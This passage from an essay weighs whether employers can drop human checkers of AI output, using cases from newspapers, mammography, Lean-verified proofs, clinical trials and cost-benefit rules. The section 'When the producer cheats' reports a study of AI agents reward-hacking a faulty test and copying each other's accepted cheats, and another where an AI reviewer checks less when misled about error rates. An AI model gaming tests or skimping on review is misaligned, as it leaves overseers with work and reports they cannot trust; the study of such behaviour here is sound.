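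Two examples in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* suggest that people miss such errors for lack of attention rather than lack of knowledge. In the first, a one-line change looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer admitted that they would not have caught it. In the second, the AI reviewer found a fault that was silently wiping stored encryption keys. The fault was in code next to the part the programmer had changed, where a human reviewer reading only the change would have had little reason to look. Both examples come from the vendor, which would pick its best ones.

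All of this is evidence for adding an AI reviewer, but an employer who wants to remove the human reviewer needs to know the share of human-caught errors that the AI would also have caught. AI and human reviewers could find the same number of errors but different ones, as the two methods of reading mammograms did in CADET II.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematical proofs avoid most of these problems if someone writes them in Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems or a few basic axioms. It accepts or rejects the proof by fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive or strange the argument looks, or on whether a mathematician or an AI model wrote it. Because the kernel doesn't interpret the argument, it can't share the model's misunderstandings.

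At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption designed to resist quantum computers, with proofs in Lean. An internal version of Claude had found the results. Referees don't need to read those proofs line by line to know that the formal theorems are true.

Someone has to check that the formal theorems are the ones the papers describe. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a blog post, notes that formal correctness does not prove that the theorems match every published claim, and links to a file called "departures" in Anthropic's repository. Hyde's proofreader had the same problem when the manuscript itself was wrong.

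Such mismatches can be small. When Lean subtracts 5 from 3 using natural numbers, which cannot be negative, the answer is 0. Dividing a number by zero also gives 0. Someone who copies a formula from a paper without allowing for these conventions can end up proving a different theorem. Contradictory assumptions are worse. If a theorem states that a code is secure whenever a certain number is both above 5 and below 3, the kernel will accept a proof of it, because no such number exists and the theorem never applies to any code. A reader also needs to confirm that the author has not added a convenient axiom, which takes moments because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem.

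The person therefore has much less to check than the whole proof, but may need more expertise, because the definitions alone can be long and technical. One misunderstanding could also affect all three steps if the same model writes the paper, translates its claims into Lean and then confirms that the translation is faithful. It would be safer for a mathematician who has not seen the paper to translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language, and for someone else to compare the result with the paper's claim.

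People also have to work out what a true theorem means in practice. The main lattice result concerns how quickly certain problems get harder as they get larger. Number 10, citing an assessment by cryptographers, notes that such an improvement does not by itself let anyone break real encryption.

Programmers can also use Lean to prove that software meets a specification, but most software has no precise statement of what it is supposed to do. Anthropic tests its code against rules such as "user A can never read user B's data". The rule is short enough for anyone to agree with, but proving that code follows it would first require defining "read" and "user B's data". If the definition covered the main database but omitted the backups, the proof could be valid even though user A could still read user B's data in the backups.

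## The argument from these cases to AI, premise by premise

No program can check most AI output the way Lean's kernel checks a proof, so organisations still have to decide whether people should read it. The history of checking jobs suggests an argument for keeping human checkers:

1. When employers removed dedicated checkers, more errors escaped, unless an equally good check replaced them or the errors stopped arising.
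2. For much AI output, nobody has shown that either exception applies.
3. Human checkers catch a material share of AI errors.
4. So removing them now would let more errors escape.

Someone who wants to remove the checkers can answer with a rival argument:

1. AI will soon make fewer errors than people and their checkers together.
2. Human checking cannot keep up with the volume of AI output.
3. A check that exists in name only gives false assurance.
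4. So organisations should stop relying on human checkers.

Removing the checkers might let more errors through and still make sense, if the errors cost less than the checking.

### Quiet successes and quiet failures

The claim about history rests on a biased sample, because a newspaper that prints a libel after closing its copy desk probably gets more coverage than one that notices no difference. Even among the recorded cases, errors did not always seem to rise. Published corrections fell at the St. Louis Post-Dispatch as its copy desk shrank, and a cancer centre in Singapore logged fewer medication errors after it dropped double-checks.

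One clinical trial successfully did without a routine check, but this came to light only because its funder later insisted on one. Trials usually employ monitors to compare the trial's database with patients' medical records, which can take up to 30% of the budget. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of COVID-19 drugs that skipped this comparison while it enrolled 1,111 patients. Instead, staff filled in a short daily checklist for each patient, and at some hospitals software copied laboratory results straight from the medical record. After the trial arms had closed, the funder required monitors to check 23% of the forms. The check changed 0.36% of the data fields and did not alter the trial's conclusions. It took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or almost $5,000 for each field changed.

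The researchers were assessing their own trial, but this is much better evidence than a count of corrections, because someone went back and looked for the errors. It also fits the argument's exception for errors that stop arising, since the trial's designers had worked hard to prevent mistakes before they dropped the check. An earlier paper, *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, also found that checking left the main conclusions unchanged, though the checking turned up missing scans that affected a secondary result.

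Quiet failures go unrecorded too, because the error records often disappear with the checkers, and nobody knows whether the missing cases are mostly successes or mostly failures. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on history. If a checker removes more errors than they add, and nothing else changes, more errors must escape once the checker leaves. History helps show how often other changes make up for the loss. They did not make up for it among radiologists who had to correct their own reports.

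### "Nobody has shown" is weaker than "it is false"

An AI reviewer might already be as good as the human it would replace, even if nobody has tested it. The argument therefore shows only that, on current evidence, removing the checkers would probably let more errors through. It stops applying to any kind of work where a good test shows that the AI does at least as well as the human. It already no longer applies to most second readings of mammograms in programmes like Sweden's, though it still applies to the first reading.

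An employer has to check many outputs to show that errors have almost stopped arising. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, points out that finding no errors in a sample does not show that there are none. If a model gets a share *p* of its outputs wrong, the chance that *n* outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 output in 1,000 is wrong, an employer needs about 2,995 correct outputs in a row. This assumes the checker notices every error. If the checker catches only half of them, the employer needs about 6,000 outputs without a detected error.

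Copy desks also had years to learn a reporter's weaknesses, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. A new version may be better on average and worse at a particular task, so the employer would have to start counting again.

### Whether people catch enough

In several experiments, people checking AI output caught between a quarter and a half of the errors. That is a poor rate, but if an employer loses a check that catches a third of the errors, 50% more errors will get through.

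A more damaging objection is that reviewers can add more errors than they remove, as the doctors answering dermatology questions did. Checking then does harm even though people catch a material share of the AI's errors. The premise therefore has to be about the errors a checker removes minus those they add.

Checking AI output can also take so long that using AI saves no time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, argues that people can sensibly oversee a narrow tool that produces, say, a risk score, because they only have to judge whether the score makes sense in context. But when a general-purpose model does the whole analysis, verifying it means repeating it, so people get the promised savings only if they relax their oversight.

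This is convincing for work that is mostly judgment, but checking often takes far less time than the work itself. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a minute, even if the brief took a week to write. *The Checking Problem* (2026) makes this distinction for regulated firms. It says that a tool that copies fields out of documents pays for itself even if a person checks everything, but a tool that makes decisions may not.

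### Whether better AI makes checkers unnecessary

The rival argument rests on comparing AI alone with people and their checkers together. That comparison helps in deciding whether to use AI, but deciding whether to check it requires comparing AI with and without a checker. Suppose an author and an editor together let 10 errors into print, and an AI model writing the same text makes 8. Switching to the model is an improvement even without the editor. But if the editor would catch half of the model's errors, dismissing the editor doubles the number that get into print, from 4 to 8.

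How good the AI must be before checking stops being worthwhile depends on how much harm undetected errors cause, not on how well people used to do. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates this threshold for an ideal checker who knows the AI's error rate. Suppose that finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and a missed defect later takes up 600 minutes of someone's time. Another minute of checking is then worthwhile as long as more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of the drafts still contain an undetected defect.

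If the AI gets 8.5% of drafts wrong, this checker spends about 11.5 minutes on each draft and lets 0.85% of all drafts through with a defect. If a better model gets 2% wrong, the checker spends about 4 minutes on each and still lets 0.85% through. So the better model saves time without reducing defects in the finished work. The checker should stop checking only when the model's error rate falls below 0.85%, and from then on further improvements reduce the errors that escape. Real checkers don't know the error rate this precisely, and they miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

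### Whether people can keep up

Human checking seems to be falling behind in software. In the open-source AI projects that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined, the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. We would expect roughly this drop if reviewers made about as many comments as before on much more code. Some of the drop could also be because the code had fewer problems to comment on.

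Hiring doesn't solve this for long if the work keeps growing at a steady percentage. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps them from falling behind for only another 2.6 years. After that, reviewers have to skip items or rush them. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers do this without being told to, because every minute spent on one draft delays the drafts behind it, and they let more drafts through unread when the queue is long.

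The volume argument is strongest where anyone can submit work, as with patent applications or open-source code. A hospital, by contrast, has a limited number of patients, so AI doesn't give it three times as many scans to read. Even where there is too much work for reviewers to check all of it, they can still check some.

### Checks in name only

The Sydney nurses' primed checks suggest that the worry about false assurance is justified. *Comprehension Audits* goes further and calls approval of AI-written work "meaningless" if the approver doesn't understand the work.

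Misplaced trust can also weaken a check that would otherwise work. Lijo gave an AI reviewer a series of AI-written briefs, each with nine figures to check against company filings. When the reviewer knew the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When Lijo told it the rate was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs. Because the reviewer was an AI, the experiment provides little direct evidence about people, but a person who believes that someone else has already checked a document has a similar reason to skim it.

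An organisation whose check exists only in name can stop describing the work as checked, or it can make the check real. To make checks real in AI research, *Comprehension Audits* proposes that independent auditors pick some pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. Development would stop if they couldn't. AI companies have not yet tried this. None of this is a reason to remove a check that measurably catches errors.

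### One fault, many users

A newspaper's errors came from many people who mostly made separate mistakes. A Linotype operator who dropped a line spoiled one story. A fault in a popular AI model can turn up in the work of everyone who uses it, and comparing their work won't expose the fault.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models this for scientific papers. Suppose careful researchers get a question right 75% of the time, independently of one another, so that with enough papers the majority is right. Other researchers repeat one AI model's answer. Once this second group writes more than a third of the papers, the majority is right only when the AI is right, because the careful papers with the correct answer make up less than half of the total.

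Repeated errors in a model's output can also make a checker more valuable. The checker can report the fault to the developer, who may be able to fix it for everyone, whereas an editor who corrected a reporter's misunderstanding corrected it only for that reporter.

### When the producer cheats

Past checkers mostly dealt with honest mistakes. A typist who hit the wrong key was not trying to get the error past the verifier. But AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, sometimes cheat, for example by writing code that passes a test without solving the problem.

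In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether agents pick up cheating from each other. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. They were told not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

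Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check marked any code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

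Catching cheats did not always prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from an honest agent worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had not been labelled in the record, compared with 82% if it had already been labelled as accepted.

The formula for escaped errors assumes that the number of errors made is fixed, but here one accepted cheat leads to more, so a poor check can increase the number of errors as well as miss them. Timing also matters more than it did for a proofreader, because a person who reviews the finished work may catch the first cheat only after other agents have copied it. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

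All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and no human reviewers took part. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, so for this kind of error, which model does the work may matter more than who checks it.

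### When a check is worth its cost

Even if removing the checkers would let more errors escape, it isn't necessarily a mistake. A check pays for itself when

items × error rate × conditional detection rate × loss per error > cost of the check

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 items and gets 1% of them wrong. A checker who costs $2 per item catches half of those 100 errors, so checking costs $20,000 and catches 50 errors. It breaks even if each error would have cost $400. At $200 per error, checking saves only $10,000 and isn't worth the money, but at $2,000 per error it saves $100,000.

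If the cost of checking each item stays the same, doubling the number of items doubles both the total cost of checking and its total benefit. Higher volume is therefore no reason to stop checking unless reviewers become scarce or expensive.

Deming gave factories a similar rule in *Out of the Crisis*, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it. A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is greater than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one. Otherwise it should inspect none. One television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to fix later, so testing would have paid only if more than 1% were bad. Only 0.015% were, and the company was wasting nearly $18 per television. In a department store, by contrast, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and a mistake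 cost $500, so mistakes in 0.1% of transactions were enough to justify checking them all.

Deming's rule assumes that inspectors find every defect, that a final test catches any bad part before the product leaves, and that the defect rate is stable. AI output often has no final test, and a new model version can suddenly change the error rate. Papadakis analysed several manufacturing examples and found that some factories still could not stop mass inspection after a long time and would need full inspection indefinitely.

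Lonkar adjusts the rule to account for imperfect reviewers by counting the errors that remain after review, including any the reviewer introduced. Review is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by more than the cost of a review divided by the loss per error. By this rule, a review like the dermatologists' would not be worthwhile even if it were free.

The rule is a poor guide when an error could do irreversible harm. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion the same as a certain loss of $1,000, though only the first could bankrupt a company. Many people would also refuse to put a price on a patient's death. Someone other than the employer may bear the loss, as when a slaughterhouse's customers fall ill. Employers also need to know the error rate to apply the rule, and they can learn it only by checking some of the work.

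### Everything, a sample or the risky items

Laboratories that read cervical smears have compared these three options directly. In *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008) used all three over a year in which a clinic evaluated 6,135 smears. Routine reading found 71.3% of the abnormal smears.

| Extra check | Missed cases found | Relative time |
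|---|---|---|
| Quick look at every smear | 132 | 2 |
| Full review of smears that met risk criteria | 32 | 2 |
| Full review of a random 10% | 7 | 1 |

The quick look at everything was easily the best way to find missed cases, though about a third of the abnormalities it flagged were not real. But it suits errors visible at a glance. An invented symptom in a medical note looks like any other symptom, so skimming ten times as many notes would do little to expose it.

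A random sample is bad at catching errors, since checking 10% of the work can't find more than about 10% of them. It is much better at measuring them. Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues (2008), in *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses*, dismissed their 10% sample as inefficient, but their own figures suggest a use for it. A 60-second look at 3,067 smears that had passed as negative turned up 77 abnormal ones. A fuller review of just 370 of them turned up 22. If those 370 were typical, a full review of all 3,067 would have found about 180, so the quick look missed more than half. (The figures from Tavares and colleagues point the other way, but 7 cases are too few to extrapolate from with any confidence.)

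Checking only risky items can save money even when checking every item would lose money. In the example where each error costs $200, suppose software flags 1,000 of the 10,000 items as risky, and these contain 80 of the 100 errors. Checking them costs $2,000 and saves $8,000, while checking the other 9,000 would cost $18,000 and save $2,000.

How the software picks items for people to check matters a lot. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated ways of directing the staff who double-check American food-benefit claims. A risk score picks out claims that resemble past mistakes, while an AI system flags specific discrepancies in the documents. Of 27 jurisdictions with too many payment errors, risk scores alone brought 25 below the federal threshold, AI flags alone 19, and the two together 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both succeeded,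 risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. Part of that saving comes from the paper's assumptions that checking a flag takes half as long as an ordinary check and is more likely to correct the error. The AI also can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, which is why flags alone fell short in some places.

Any method of picking risky items will have blind spots like this. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* reports that clinical-trial monitors feared missing systematic errors when they made fewer visits. Checking a small random sample of the unflagged items is a cheap precaution. In the $200 example, checking 300 of the other 9,000 items would cost $600, and a checker who catches half the errors would usually find none. If a new version of the model raised the error rate among those items to 2%, the checker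 would find three errors on average and have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.
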